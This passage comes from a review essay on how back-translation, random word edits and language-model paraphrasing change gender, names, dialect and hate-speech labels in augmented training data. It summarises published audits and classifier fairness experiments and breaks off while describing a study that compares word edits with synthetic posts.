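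Newer test sets are much larger but still show a male default. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, tested NLLB, Meta's open translation model for 200 languages, on sentences about "veterans" and "kids" whose gender the English leaves open. In the four languages they scored, the model's output overlapped more with the masculine human translation than with the feminine one, by an average of 12 points out of 100. The gap rose to 14 points when the sentence also mentioned race or ethnicity. Some of the gap is due to ordinary grammar, since a masculine plural such as the Spanish "niños" can also mean children of both sexes.

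### Same-gender couples

In the Spanish sentence "La abogada besó a su esposa" ("The lawyer kissed her wife"), "abogada" shows that the lawyer is a woman, but "su" can mean "his" or "her", so a translation system has to use "abogada" to choose the right English pronoun. Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), in *Whose wife is it anyway?*, generated up to 3,000 sentences like this in each of Spanish, French and Italian by combining 100 occupations with five romantic situations and six words for a partner. They counted a translation as correct if the English pronoun matched the gender of the person mentioned first.

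Amazon's system did best. Its accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent, was 100 percent on different-gender couples but only 51 percent on same-gender ones, where Google's and Microsoft's systems did worse. Accuracy across the three systems ranged from 15 percent when the first person was a judge to 66 percent for an athlete. The odds of a correct pronoun were about twenty times lower with "husband" or "wife" than with "fiancé" or "fiancée", other things being equal. Stewart and Mihalcea suspect that the systems tend to produce a likely English sentence rather than a faithful one, and "his wife" is much more likely than "her wife" after "the lawyer kissed".

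This kind of error is easy to overlook in augmented data. "The lawyer kissed his wife" is fluent and harmless, so the label copied from the original sentence still fits, and a count of words like "gay" and "lesbian" wouldn't change. But the copy no longer mentions a lesbian couple. Stewart and Mihalcea didn't test this, but if insults use the identity terms and everyday mentions more often use phrases like "her wife", back-translation could remove the harmless examples and leave the insults.

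### Names and ethnicity

The most informative audit for ethnicity is also the closest to back-translation. *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet* (Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 934 name records from New York City births, each strongly associated with one ethnic group and one gender. The names were placed in 16 English sentences, such as "Pleased to meet you" and lines from professional biographies. Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and the open OPUS-MT models translated the sentences into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and then back into English, for a total of 179,328 round trips. A name counted as correct only if it came back letter for letter.

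The table shows the odds of a correct return relative to White men's names, adjusted for sentence, system and pivot language.

| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 0.92 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic | 1.21 | 0.69 |

The systems did much worse with the names of Black and Hispanic women, but they did not do worse with minority names in general. Hispanic and Asian men's names came back intact more often than White men's. The odds of a name coming back intact were 41 percent lower for Black women than for White men, which Sandoval and colleagues wrongly describe as 41 percent more frequent mistranslation. If 80 percent of White men's names came back intact, which is close to the model's baseline, the figure would be about 70 percent for Black women's names and 73 percent for Hispanic women's. The error rate would then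 be 30 percent for Black women's names and 20 percent for White men's, a 50 percent increase.

The baseline is unusual because the most distinctively White male names in the New York data are Moshe, Chaim and Mordechai, which presumably appear less often in a translation system's training data than John or Michael. A comparison with more common names might have shown wider gaps.

Most of these errors would do little harm to a training set. The largest category was spelling changes, such as "Hanna" for "Hannah", which matter to the person but not to a toxicity label. Others change the sentence's meaning and would do more harm. After translation into Spanish and back, "Journee is a British poet" became "Girls are a British poet", and "Miracle is a software engineer" became a statement about a miracle. Sandoval and colleagues found no systematic difference between groups in the mix of errors,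 so the groups with more errors probably have more of the serious ones too. Sentences with Black women's names also scored about one point lower overall on BLEU compared with the originals.

Even a correct translation can remove information from a name. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) notes that many names signal gender through characters or pronunciation that disappear in English spelling, and that automated systems do much worse on East Asian names. A system back-translating a Chinese dataset through English would have to recover each name's original characters from its English spelling.

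### Hostile meanings and added insults

A translation system can also keep the group in a sentence but change what is said about it. Many English words have both a favorable and an unfavorable meaning, and Chinese often uses different words for the two. "Proud", for example, can be translated as satisfied or as arrogant. Wang and colleagues put 30 such words into short sentences and changed only who the sentence was about. One commercial system translated "slack" as lazy in "Alice is slack" and as leisurely in "James is slack". *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from July 2019, when Google Translate's Chinese for "good research" meant "very good" research if men did it and "a lot" of research if women did.

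Wang and colleagues then tried words for race and nationality in the same sentences. "Black man" and "Japanese man" drew the most negative translations, and "Asian" and "Australian" the most positive. This is direct but limited evidence that a word for race can change the tone of a translation. The reported results come from one system translating in one direction, and with 30 sentences per group, a single different word moves the score by more than three points. The results are also hard to read as a ranking of races, because "Asian" and "Japanese man" landed at opposite ends. Across the celebrities' names the team tested, women and men came out about equally well on average.

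In the largest audit, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) looked for insults that appear only in the translation. They used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a test set that inserts nearly 600 descriptions of people into simple patterns ("I am a disabled parent"). A translation counted as toxic if it contained a word from a list of insults and obscenities in that language. The share of toxic translations ranged from 0 to 5 percent across languages and was below 1 percent in all but 13.

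Descriptions of sexual orientation led to added toxicity in 1.5 percent of translations, those of gender and sex in 0.7 percent and those of ability or disability in 0.4 percent. Race and ethnicity were not among the highest categories. Made-up words had the highest rate, 3 percent, which suggests that much of the added toxicity arises when the system replaces unfamiliar words with familiar ones. One Catalan translation of "gangly child" included a word meaning "bastard". In about three-quarters of the toxic translations, the toxic word corresponded to the description of the person.

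A few words account for many of the toxic translations. Each description appeared in about 780 sentences, and "queer" led to a toxic mistranslation in 374 of its sentences in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan. The French cases equal almost a quarter of all the toxic translations that a native speaker confirmed in that language. Native speakers found that almost every flagged sentence in French and Spanish was toxic, but that 59 percent of the flags in Simplified Chinese were false alarms.

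When translation is used for augmentation, added toxicity could unexpectedly make a classifier miss abuse of a group rather than censor the group. If "I am a queer parent" comes back with a slur and keeps the label "not toxic", the classifier learns that the slur is harmless. Conversely, if a translation softens an insult and keeps the label "toxic", the classifier learns to treat mild text about a group as abuse. Costa-jussà and colleagues deliberately left deleted toxicity out of their definition, so their figures cover only added toxicity.

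### African American English and other dialects

Bias can enter before translation begins, when a tool identifies the language of a text. Blodgett (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, found that these tools mistook tweets in African American English for another language more often than tweets by white users. The gap persisted across 20,000 tweets after accounting for length. An augmentation program that filters texts by language would therefore lose more of these tweets, and one that detects the language automatically could translate them from the wrong language.

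Some of the clearest figures on the translation step itself concern Arabic. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) scored Google's system on translation between English and a range of dialects. Standard Arabic scored 48 BLEU into English and 22 from English, while Lebanese Arabic scored 27 into English and 2 from English. Scores for different dialects aren't strictly comparable, but a score of 2 means that the output had almost nothing in common with the Lebanese reference. Back-translating Lebanese posts through English would probably preserve much of the meaning but lose the dialect. *CODET* (2023) gives an example in which a popular system translates standard Italian perfectly but copies a sentence in the variety spoken in Alassio, in the northwest, without translating it. In back-translation, that would produce a useless but harmless duplicate of the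 original sentence.

Large language models can be asked to write in a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,495 tweets from African American English into standard English and back again, to create material for testing other models. The safety filter blocked only ten tweets, too few to change the balance between offensive and harmless tweets much. But the researchers requested African American English for the return translation, whereas ordinary back-translation through German does not specify a dialect. The study was also not designed to audit Gemini as a translator.

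The evidence that translators are racially skewed is therefore incomplete. Sandoval and colleagues measured the unequal treatment of names over a full round trip. Wang and colleagues measured a change of tone with words for race, though on a small scale. In the earlier worked example, amplification occurred because the generator dropped a group's name more often from harmless comments than from hateful ones. For race, this pattern is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing hateful and harmless sentences about the same group, but these audits compare groups with each other. Costa-jussà and colleagues come closest, since they found the most added toxicity in patterns such as "I hate", but they counted new insults, not lost group names. It is also unknown whether African American English disappears from harmless tweets faster than from offensive ones.

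### Language models as translators

Much of this evidence comes from dedicated translation systems between 2018 and 2023, and many people would now use a chatbot instead, but the link between jobs and pronouns carried over to at least one early language model. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2024) describes a 2023 test by Ghosh and Caliskan in which one of OpenAI's GPT models translated 50 Bengali sentences that used a gender-neutral pronoun. Doctors became "he" and nurses became "she". When the sentence also mentioned an action, the action affected the pronoun more than the job did, so a doctor who cooked or cleaned the house became "she". Similar tests in Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish produced much the same results.

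More recent translations of text about social groups can be good overall. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), native speakers rated machine translations of 100 English texts in each language, half of them stereotypical and half anti-stereotypical. They judged 90 percent of the Chinese translations and 79 percent of the Japanese ones completely faithful. Another 6 percent of the Chinese and 17.5 percent of the Japanese translations received the next grade down, for small flaws. The rating scale lists wrong or missing gender pronouns as an example of a small flaw, but these errors may matter for fairness.

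Of the older findings, the link between occupation and pronoun is the most likely to still hold, because it appeared in different kinds of system five years apart. The male default also persisted in NLLB in 2024. The exact percentages, however, are not reliable estimates for a language model released in 2026. Prates and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Google could change its system at any time, and the 2020 style shifts and 2022 racial differences in tone were also measured in commercial services at particular points in time.

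### One pass or two

Except for the one by Sandoval and colleagues, these audits mostly test translation in one direction, or test the two directions separately. In back-translation, an error's effect on the final copy depends on the type of error.

Some gender errors disappear when a sentence is translated back into English. If the German translation uses the masculine form of "developer" for Gloria, the mistake doesn't show in English because "developer" has no gender, just as the neighbour's gender was lost in the first example. The high error rates for women's names in German therefore overstate the damage to back-translated English sentences, unless the wrong gender reappears in a later pronoun.

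Other errors persist whichever pass they occur in. To preserve "The lawyer kissed her wife", the first pass has to choose the female "abogada", and the second has to produce "her". If the first pass makes the lawyer a man, the sentence now describes a different-gender couple, and the second pass will almost certainly write "his wife". Because the second pass would so rarely correct the first, Amazon's 51 percent is close to the largest share of such sentences that a round trip could have preserved. Any errors in the first pass would reduce the share actually preserved.

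Even the direction in which a round trip would shift writing style is uncertain. For Italian, translation moved the style towards men's writing in both directions, so a round trip might add the two shifts together, while the opposite shifts for German might cancel out. The published percentages can't simply be added, because each comes from a different classifier and the second translation would start from machine-translated text instead of a real review. A better test would translate English reviews into another language and back, then run the same English classifier on the originals and the copies.

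## What comparisons of original and augmented text show

Most of the translation audits used test sentences written by researchers. Real training data are messier, and the most direct way to see how a generator changes them is to have people read each copy beside its original. They can judge whether the copy still fits the original's label and still mentions the same group.

### Replaced words and lost insults

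Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, augmented about 10,000 posts from the question site Ask.fm and 3,843 tweets, along with film reviews and quiz-style questions. They replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, predictions from the masked language model BERT, or neighbours from FastText, which places words used in similar contexts close together. They also back-translated the texts through several languages and asked a GPT-3.5 model for new versions. They then read 500 sentences for each method, and the table gives the percentage whose label no longer fitted.

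| | Ask.fm, bullying | Ask.fm, other | Tweets, offensive | Tweets, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| FastText neighbours | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| BERT predictions | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Back-translation | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

All three kinds of word replacement damaged abusive posts more often than harmless ones. An insult often depends on one word, and most of the words that could replace it are milder, but a random replacement rarely turns a harmless post into abuse. Film reviews showed a similar imbalance. With WordNet synonyms, 4 to 5 percent of positive reviews changed label, compared with at most 1 percent of negative ones.

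BERT picks words that fit the surrounding text, but they may not fit the label. In one bullying post about people who "hate you on myspace", it replaced "hate" with "love". FastText's neighbours for "gay" included "lesbian" and "queer" but also "brave", "festal" and "sunny", so "He is gay" could become "he is sunny". Back-translation has trouble with negation. Translating a positive review into Hindi and back turned "not a waste of time" into "don't waste time".

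In another case, back-translation removed the mention of the group. The post "Wait gay, why didn't you tell him that?" became "Wait, why didn't you tell him that?" and kept its bullying label. The system may have dropped "gay" as noise because people rarely address someone that way. The label is now wrong, but the error probably doesn't make a classifier more likely to flag posts that mention gay people. It adds an example labeled as bullying without the word "gay", which slightly weakens the link between the word and the label. Replacing "hate" with "love" does more harm if the post names a group, because "I love gay people" would then be labeled as abuse.

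### What a round trip loses

Bourgeade, Casola and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation through Back-Translation for Stereotypes and Irony Detection*, applied a stricter test, checking whether each copy kept the full meaning of the original, including any stereotype or irony. They drew 200 French and Italian messages from two datasets, one of replies to racist hoaxes and one of online conversations that annotators had checked for irony. They back-translated the messages with Google Translate, after rejecting an open model from Meta because it made too many mistakes. Four of the researchers compared the copies with the originals and marked at most one kind of problem per message. The table averages their results over both languages and both datasets.

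| Pivot language | Meaning changed | Any problem |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 31% |
| French (for Italian) or Italian (for French) | 29% | 43% |
| Arabic | 34% | 53% |

Many of the errors involve vulgar or idiomatic phrases. "Elle n'a rien à foutre", a crude way of implying that a woman is lazy, became a statement that she had nothing to worry about after translation into Arabic and back. In an Italian message that accused "the Asians" of plotting something, "un virus della madonna" ("one hell of a virus") became a "Madonna virus". The translation kept the accusation and the reference to Asians but lost the original tone.

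Translation into a pivot language can also pass through a second, hidden pivot. When translating Italian into Arabic, the system rendered "gratis" ("free of charge") as the word for freedom. Bourgeade and colleagues suspect that it went through English, where "free" has both meanings. With English as the pivot, they also found errors in grammatical gender, which English mostly doesn't mark, but the category that included these errors never exceeded 4 percent of messages.

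The published error rates combine messages that contain a stereotype with messages that don't, so they can't show whether back-translation removes stereotypes more often than it damages neutral remarks about migrants. How a classifier learns to label messages about migrants would depend on that difference.

Each translation might also make text more neutral. Tran, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Accenture at CheckThat! 2023* to explain why back-translation worked poorly when they trained classifiers to tell opinion from fact in news sentences. They back-translated only the opinionated sentences, which were rarer. In Arabic, adding one copy of each, translated into English and back, gave about three more correct answers on 445 test sentences. When they added two more copies, which also passed through Spanish or French, the classifier got about seven fewer right than it had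 without augmentation.

Their evidence for a drift towards neutrality is thin. In their main example, a question about Egypt's share of the Nile, the three versions have much the same tone. They also scored the copies' sentiment with a word list. The average fell from 0.097 to 0.032 in Italian but rose from 0.022 to 0.055 in Arabic, where they had measured the drop in accuracy. Average sentiment is also a poor guide to opinion, because the scores of furious and delighted sentences cancel out.

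A simpler explanation is that the copies changed the balance of the training set. Opinionated sentences rose from 24 to 55 percent of the set, and the share of sentences flagged as opinion that really were fell from 50 to 47 percent. Copying only the hateful comments in a dataset has the same effect, even if the copies are perfect.

### Deleting one word

Wei and Zou did not have anyone read their randomly edited sentences, but we can calculate how often a particular word disappears from their recommended settings. Their method, EDA, applies random deletion to about a quarter of the copies it makes. For a dataset of 500 sentences, they recommend 16 copies of each sentence and a deletion rate of 5 percent. Deletion then removes a given word, such as "not", from 1.25 percent of the copies of sentences that contain it, and about 18 percent of those sentences produce at least one copy without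 it. For datasets of 5,000 sentences or more, they recommend four copies and a rate of 10 percent, and the corresponding figures are 2.5 percent of copies and about 10 percent of sentences.

These invented examples show what a single deletion can do.

| Original | Label | Deleted word | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are not terrorists | harmless | not | Muslims are terrorists |
| Gay people are not welcome here | hateful | not | Gay people are welcome here |
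| Get the Muslims out of here | hateful | Muslims | Get the out of here |
| I'm queer, not broken | harmless | queer | I'm, not broken |

The first copy teaches a classifier that an attack on Muslims is harmless, and the second teaches it that welcoming gay people is hateful. The third keeps the hateful label but has no target. The last copy loses a harmless use of "queer", a reclaimed insult that many of the people it was aimed at now use for themselves. If EDA had deleted "not" instead, the result would have been "I'm queer, broken", still labeled harmless.

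Deleting a word is more likely to obscure the meaning of a short post than a long one, because fewer words remain to show what the writer meant. In an example that *Can We Achieve More with Less?* takes from a discussion between Wikipedia editors, "how can you block me when you're just an editor" became "how can you me when youre just an editor". Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) warn in *AEDA* that such deletions can mislead a classifier. Their own method only inserts punctuation marks, so it can't remove a group's name or a "not".

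According to *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), random deletion and swapping are worse at preserving labels than synonym replacement and insertion, but improve classifiers more. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that the augmented text still matches its original labels.

It isn't obvious which dialects word deletion would distort most. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works and "he working" means that he is working now, so deleting "be" changes the meaning. Deleting "is" from the standard English "he is working" only makes the sentence ungrammatical. But deleting "never" reverses the meaning of the standard English "I never said that", while the double negative "I ain't never said that" keeps its meaning. Neither Wei and Zou nor *Can We Achieve More with Less?* compared dialects or groups, so the net effect is unknown.

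### Hateful posts in polite language

Language models make far fewer grammatical mistakes, but they can change a text more thoroughly. For *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) used posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit that earlier annotators had marked for hate speech and for the groups mentioned. They gave each post to three models from 2023, Llama-2, Mistral and Mixtral, with the instruction "Paraphrase this text", which didn't mention keeping the label. Two annotators with expertise in hate speech then labelled 3,000 paraphrases, 1,000 from each model. Half came from hateful posts and half from harmless ones.

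Almost half of the paraphrases changed label, mostly from hateful to harmless. Since only half the originals were hateful, between about half and nine-tenths of the hateful posts must have stopped being hateful. Only 1 or 2 percent of the paraphrases had bad grammar, so a check for fluent English would have missed the label changes.

In one example, a crude demand to stop "this queer feminist" nonsense became "kindly halt this conduct", followed by a description of "unconventional gender identities and feminist ideologies". The hostility is still there, but the word "queer" is gone, and no ordinary user would write like that. In a separate test, the annotators could tell machine-written posts from human ones 88 percent of the time. (Three-quarters of the posts were machine-written, so calling every post machine-written would have scored 75 percent.)

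The models refused to paraphrase the post, or described it instead of rewriting it, in 14 percent of cases for Llama-2, 11 percent for Mistral and 5 percent for Mixtral. Casula and colleagues counted all of these outputs as harmless, which inflates the share of changed labels, though for Mixtral by no more than 5 percentage points.

A smaller number of harmless posts became hateful, often because the model's paraphrase lost their sarcasm. One post mocked the idea that brown people are "barbaric" for defending their homes, but the paraphrase literally called them savage for doing so.

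### Which groups disappear

More than a third of the paraphrases did not mention the group named in the original at all. They often dropped mentions of gender, race and sexuality, and dropped religion and disability less often. When a post mentioned more than one kind of identity, as in posts about Black women, over half of the paraphrases kept only one or none.

The earlier worked example assumed that a paraphrasing model would drop a group's name more often from harmless comments than from hateful ones. The opposite seems more likely for slurs, because a slur both names and insults the group, so a model that removes the insult may also remove the reference to the group. If this is the main reason group names disappear, the hateful share of posts that name the group would fall, as it did in the example when the rates were reversed. Casula and colleagues report the losses for hateful and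 harmless posts together, so their published results don't show which rate is higher, but someone could calculate both rates from the annotated paraphrases they released.

Removing slurs can also increase bias by tying words for the group itself more closely to hate, an effect the worked example left out. Casula and colleagues listed the ten words most characteristic of hateful posts about each group, before and after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing removed the slurs from every list. With Mixtral, "woman" moved to first place for gender and "homosexual" to first for sexuality.

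A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. A dataset has 120 posts that contain the word "woman", 20 of them hateful, and 80 other hateful posts that use a slur for women instead. A model paraphrases each post once, keeping "woman" wherever it appears and replacing half of the slurs with it. The paraphrases then include 60 hateful and 100 harmless posts with the word "woman". When they are added to the originals, 80 of the 280 posts containing "woman" are hateful, so the hateful share rises from 17 to 29 percent. The word has become a stronger sign of hate in the training data, even though the model only removed slurs.

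The word lists suggest that this happened but don't prove it. Because they are rankings, other words move up when the slurs disappear, even if their link with hate hasn't changed. Some group names, including "gay", "muslim" and "jews", were already on the lists before augmentation. The lists also contain words that reflect the models' style. "Individuals" ranks near the top for every group in Mixtral's output, and Llama-2's lists include "respectful" and "derogatory", which probably come from its refusals. A classifier trained on Llama-2's output could learn to treat calls for respect as a sign of hate speech.

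### Is safety training to blame?

Casula and colleagues suspect that the models softened the posts because developers train them to avoid offensive language. Llama-2, which had official safeguards, refused most often and changed slightly more labels than the other two. But Mistral and Mixtral showed the same overall pattern without an official moderation mechanism, so Casula and colleagues conclude that safeguards may not be the only cause.

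Jahan and colleagues' results are a stronger reason for doubt. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 to avoid offensive text, yet almost all of its versions of abusive posts kept their label. For example, it rewrote "You judgmental hoe" as "You bigot whore". The results may differ from Casula and colleagues' because of the instructions. Casula and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase, while Jahan and colleagues told the model that its job was to help with data moderation, gave it the label and asked for sentences that matched. Safety training may make a model more likely to soften a hateful post, but apparently the model doesn't always do so.

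Models also make ordinary text more formal. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares personal stories with versions rewritten by models from three companies. The rewritten stories had longer words and fewer first-person pronouns. Informal stories from Reddit changed more than written recollections that were already fairly formal, and transcripts of speech changed most. Contractions became rarer in the transcripts but slightly more common in the formal recollections, which suggests that the models were moving everything towards a single style. Slurs don't belong in that style, so they might disappear even from a model without safety training. (The style may itself come partly from training models to be polite assistants, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.)

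Neither explanation fully fits the pattern across groups. Casula and colleagues suggest that the models saw less hate speech about religion and disability in training, and so learned less caution about it. The word lists suggest a simpler reason for religion, since hateful posts often used ordinary names such as "muslims" and "jews", which a polite paraphrase can keep. But the posts about disability did rely on slurs, and most of their references to disability still survived, in phrases such as "intellectually impaired".

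A better test would give the same posts and instructions to a model before and after its safety training. Including posts that are obscene but not hateful would help show whether the model removes all coarse language or only attacks on groups.

Newer models still have trouble writing convincing abuse. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models tended to repeat the same insults when turning neutral sentences into toxic ones, whereas people used a much wider range. Even a model that produces hateful text when asked may therefore give a classifier a narrow range of examples. Removing hate seems easier. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) reports that language models asked to remove the hate from hateful posts do so about as well as people. The models in Casula and colleagues' experiment did much the same without being asked.

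### Dialect in newer models

The comparisons from 2026 mostly measure style and dialect, not whether a hateful post stays hateful. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models and found that all of them favoured standard American English, even when the user wrote in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than any other feature of the dialect. The result doesn't show what share of tweets would lose their dialect when paraphrased, because it concerns only which variety a model favours.

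*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) measures the loss of cultural markers when text in varieties of English from around the world is rewritten. The overall loss was 10 percent, but the losses were 72 percent for markers of politeness and social relations and 37 percent for vocabulary. The 10 percent must be a share of something else, because an overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts. Instructions to preserve the markers reduced the losses by 29 percent, and in *Voice Under Revision*, asking the model to keep the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third. Instructions therefore help with dialect and style, but they seem to work less well than they did for labels in Jahan and colleagues' study.

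If augmentation changes informal text most, it will probably change tweets in African American English more than tweets in standard English. How this affects the "offensive" label depends on whether harmless tweets lose the dialect more often than offensive ones, and none of these studies compared the two.

Such a comparison would need annotators who know the dialect. *Say It Another Way* (2025) had people check paraphrases that a language model had written in several styles. Agreement was low on the African American English versions, and none of the annotators had expertise in the dialect.

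### Why the rates differ so much

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, found that paraphrasing was the safest method. They augmented news, sentiment data and requests to digital assistants, and checked a tenth of the copies by hand. Every paraphrase they checked from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 kept the original's meaning and label. Back-translation also did well, partly because it changed the text so little. About 80 percent of its copies were duplicates, which they removed before checking.

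| | Texts | Generator | Copies that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cegin and colleagues | News, sentiment, requests | GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, paraphrasing | 0% |
| | | Back-translation | 1–2% |
| | | Word insertion and replacement | 3–5% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Abusive posts | GPT-3.5 | 0–0.2% |
| | | Back-translation | 1–1.5% |
| | | Word replacement | 3–5% |
| Bourgeade and colleagues | Stereotypes and irony | Back-translation through English | 16–22% |
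| | | Back-translation through Arabic | 18–44% |
| Casula and colleagues | Half hateful, half harmless | Llama-2, Mistral and Mixtral, paraphrasing | almost 50% |

The type of label explains much of the contrast between Cegin and colleagues' results and Casula and colleagues'. A hateful post may no longer be hateful once it is paraphrased politely, whereas a sports report would still be about sport. Cegin and colleagues' word edits failed mostly by getting names wrong. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats swapping one name for another as mostly safe for sentiment labels, but in hate speech such a swap can change who is under attack.

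How posts are sampled also affects the measured rate of label changes. If paraphrasing changed the label of 80 percent of hateful posts and 10 percent of harmless ones, the overall rate would be 45 percent in a sample with equal numbers of each. In Casula and colleagues' full dataset, where 26 percent of posts were hateful, it would be 28 percent. The mix of posts can't explain Jahan and colleagues' low figures, because they report abusive and harmless posts separately. But they read the first 500 sentences for each method, not a random selection. WordNet replacement produced about 62 copies of each Ask.fm post, so 500 copies in a row would come from only about eight posts.

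The checkers also had different tasks. Bourgeade and colleagues counted any change of meaning as an error, even if the label still fitted. Cegin and colleagues looked at the original, its label and the copy together, and asked whether the copy still matched. Seeing the label may make it easier to agree with. Casula and colleagues' annotators labelled the paraphrases afresh, using guidelines that count any slur or derogatory term as hate speech, whoever it is aimed at. Under that rule, removing one such word can change the label even if the rest of the post is just as hostile.

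When annotators label augmented texts afresh, ordinary disagreement between annotators also counts as label change. Casula and colleagues' two annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which corresponds to disagreeing on roughly 11 to 15 percent of texts. If they had relabelled exact copies of the originals, they would probably have changed a similar share of the labels. That share is far below the rate of change the study found, but about ten times the rate Jahan and colleagues reported for back-translated abuse.

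## Experiments with classifiers trained on back-translated, edited and paraphrased text

Comparing generated text with the originals shows what a generator changed, but not what a classifier will learn from the changes. To find that out, researchers train the same classifier with and without the altered text and compare its errors across groups. Few such experiments exist, and hardly any were designed to test whether bias in the generator caused the differences in errors.

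### Danish reviews translated into English and back

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2021), in *The Effect of Round-Trip Translation on Fairness in Sentiment Analysis*, ran the most direct experiment on back-translation. They used Google's system to translate 149,240 Danish Trustpilot reviews, by people who had stated their age and gender, into English and back. Their classifiers labelled reviews as positive or negative. The researchers split the writers of the test reviews into six groups (men and women in three age bands) and calculated each group's F1 on negative reviews. The fairness gap was the difference between the highest and lowest of these scores.

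They had reason to hope that translation would narrow the gap. Men and women of different ages choose different words, and translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. In their example, "Sally is a whiz at math" becomes "Sally is a math expert" when translated into Spanish and back. Translating the Danish reviews into English and back reduced the number of distinct words by 36 percent and moved the mix of common words in each group's reviews closer to the overall mix. If a classifier makes more mistakes on one group because of how its members write, making the groups' wording more similar should help.

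The table shows three of the nine classifiers. BERT here is a version trained on Danish, and LASER is multilingual. Each turns a review into a list of numbers, which a simpler classifier then uses to label the review. Each cell gives the lowest and highest F1 among the six groups, with the gap in brackets.

| | Original reviews throughout | Only test reviews translated | Training and test reviews translated |
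|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, nearest neighbours | 0.428–0.628 (0.200) | 0.420–0.571 (0.151) | 0.468–0.575 (0.107) |
| BERT, support vector machine | 0.642–0.750 (0.108) | 0.612–0.710 (0.098) | 0.592–0.742 (0.150) |
| LASER, support vector machine | 0.570–0.737 (0.167) | 0.580–0.705 (0.125) | 0.589–0.713 (0.124) |

Translating only the test reviews narrowed the gap for eight of the nine classifiers, by between 4 and 27 percent. The exception found almost no negative reviews in any group, so its gap meant little. Retraining on translated reviews had mixed results: four gaps narrowed, four widened and one stayed the same. Apart from the classifier that found almost no negative reviews, the largest increase was 39 percent and the largest reduction 47 percent, both with BERT. (In their abstract, Christiansen and colleagues credit the 47 percent to translating the test reviews alone, but in their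 detailed results it belongs to the retrained nearest-neighbour classifier.)

A narrower gap didn't always help the group with the lowest score. When only the test reviews were translated, the nearest-neighbour classifier's gap shrank by a quarter because its lowest score fell slightly and its highest fell further. The lowest score rose for the LASER classifier in the table, but Christiansen and colleagues report that translation consistently reduced overall accuracy. The retrained BERT support vector machine had the worst outcome, because its lowest score fell by 0.05 and its highest by less than 0.01.

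The last two columns give the most useful comparison for augmentation because the test reviews are the same and only the training text differs. If we leave out the classifier that barely worked, training on translated reviews widened the gap for five classifiers and narrowed it for three, in one case by just 0.001. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from simplifying the test reviews. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that machine translation adds its own biases and that some models are more sensitive to them than others.

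Even in this comparison, the translated reviews replaced the originals instead of adding to them, so it isn't quite augmentation. A classifier in use also has to judge untranslated reviews, in which each group still writes in its own way. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would narrow or widen on those reviews.

The smaller changes, of 0.01 or 0.02, could also be due to chance. Only 5.5 percent of the reviews were negative, so each group probably had between 250 and 420 negative reviews in the test data. With so few, a classifier that treated all six groups alike would still typically show a gap of about 0.05. Most of the reported gaps are at least twice that.

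Some researchers nevertheless use back-translation in work on fairness. *When to Invoke* (2026), a paper on toxicity and fairness in language models, balances its data partly by translating English text into Russian and back, on the assumption that this preserves the meaning and that the added variety can reduce bias. The Danish results suggest that back-translation could either increase or reduce bias.

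### More toxic comments caught, more harmless ones flagged

People usually augment toxicity data to catch more toxic comments. In *Can We Achieve More with Less?*, a neural network trained on the original data detected 69 percent of toxic comments, and one trained with added copies back-translated through German detected 81 percent. However, F1 rose only from 0.756 to 0.761. If the recall and F1 figures both describe the toxic class, precision must have fallen from about 84 to 72 percent. The number of harmless comments wrongly flagged would then have risen from about 13 to 32 for every 100 toxic comments in the test data.

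The results combine all comments, so they don't show who wrote the extra 19 or whom those comments mentioned. In the earlier example of copying only hateful comments, harmless comments with an identity term reached the threshold first. The same could happen here, even if the German translation system treated every group alike.

### Word edits against language models

Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, compared random word edits with text from language models and scored each classifier by target group. They started with 1,000 English posts from a dataset annotated for hate speech and the groups mentioned, then added up to 30,000 synthetic posts. In one version, these came from EDA, the random-edit method, which made 30 copies of each post. In the others, one of six language models wrote new posts after either being trained on the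 1,000 originals or being given three examples in its instructions. Sometimes the instructions also named a group. These combinations made 24 versions. The researchers then used a classifier trained on the originals to discard generated posts that didn't seem to fit their intended label.

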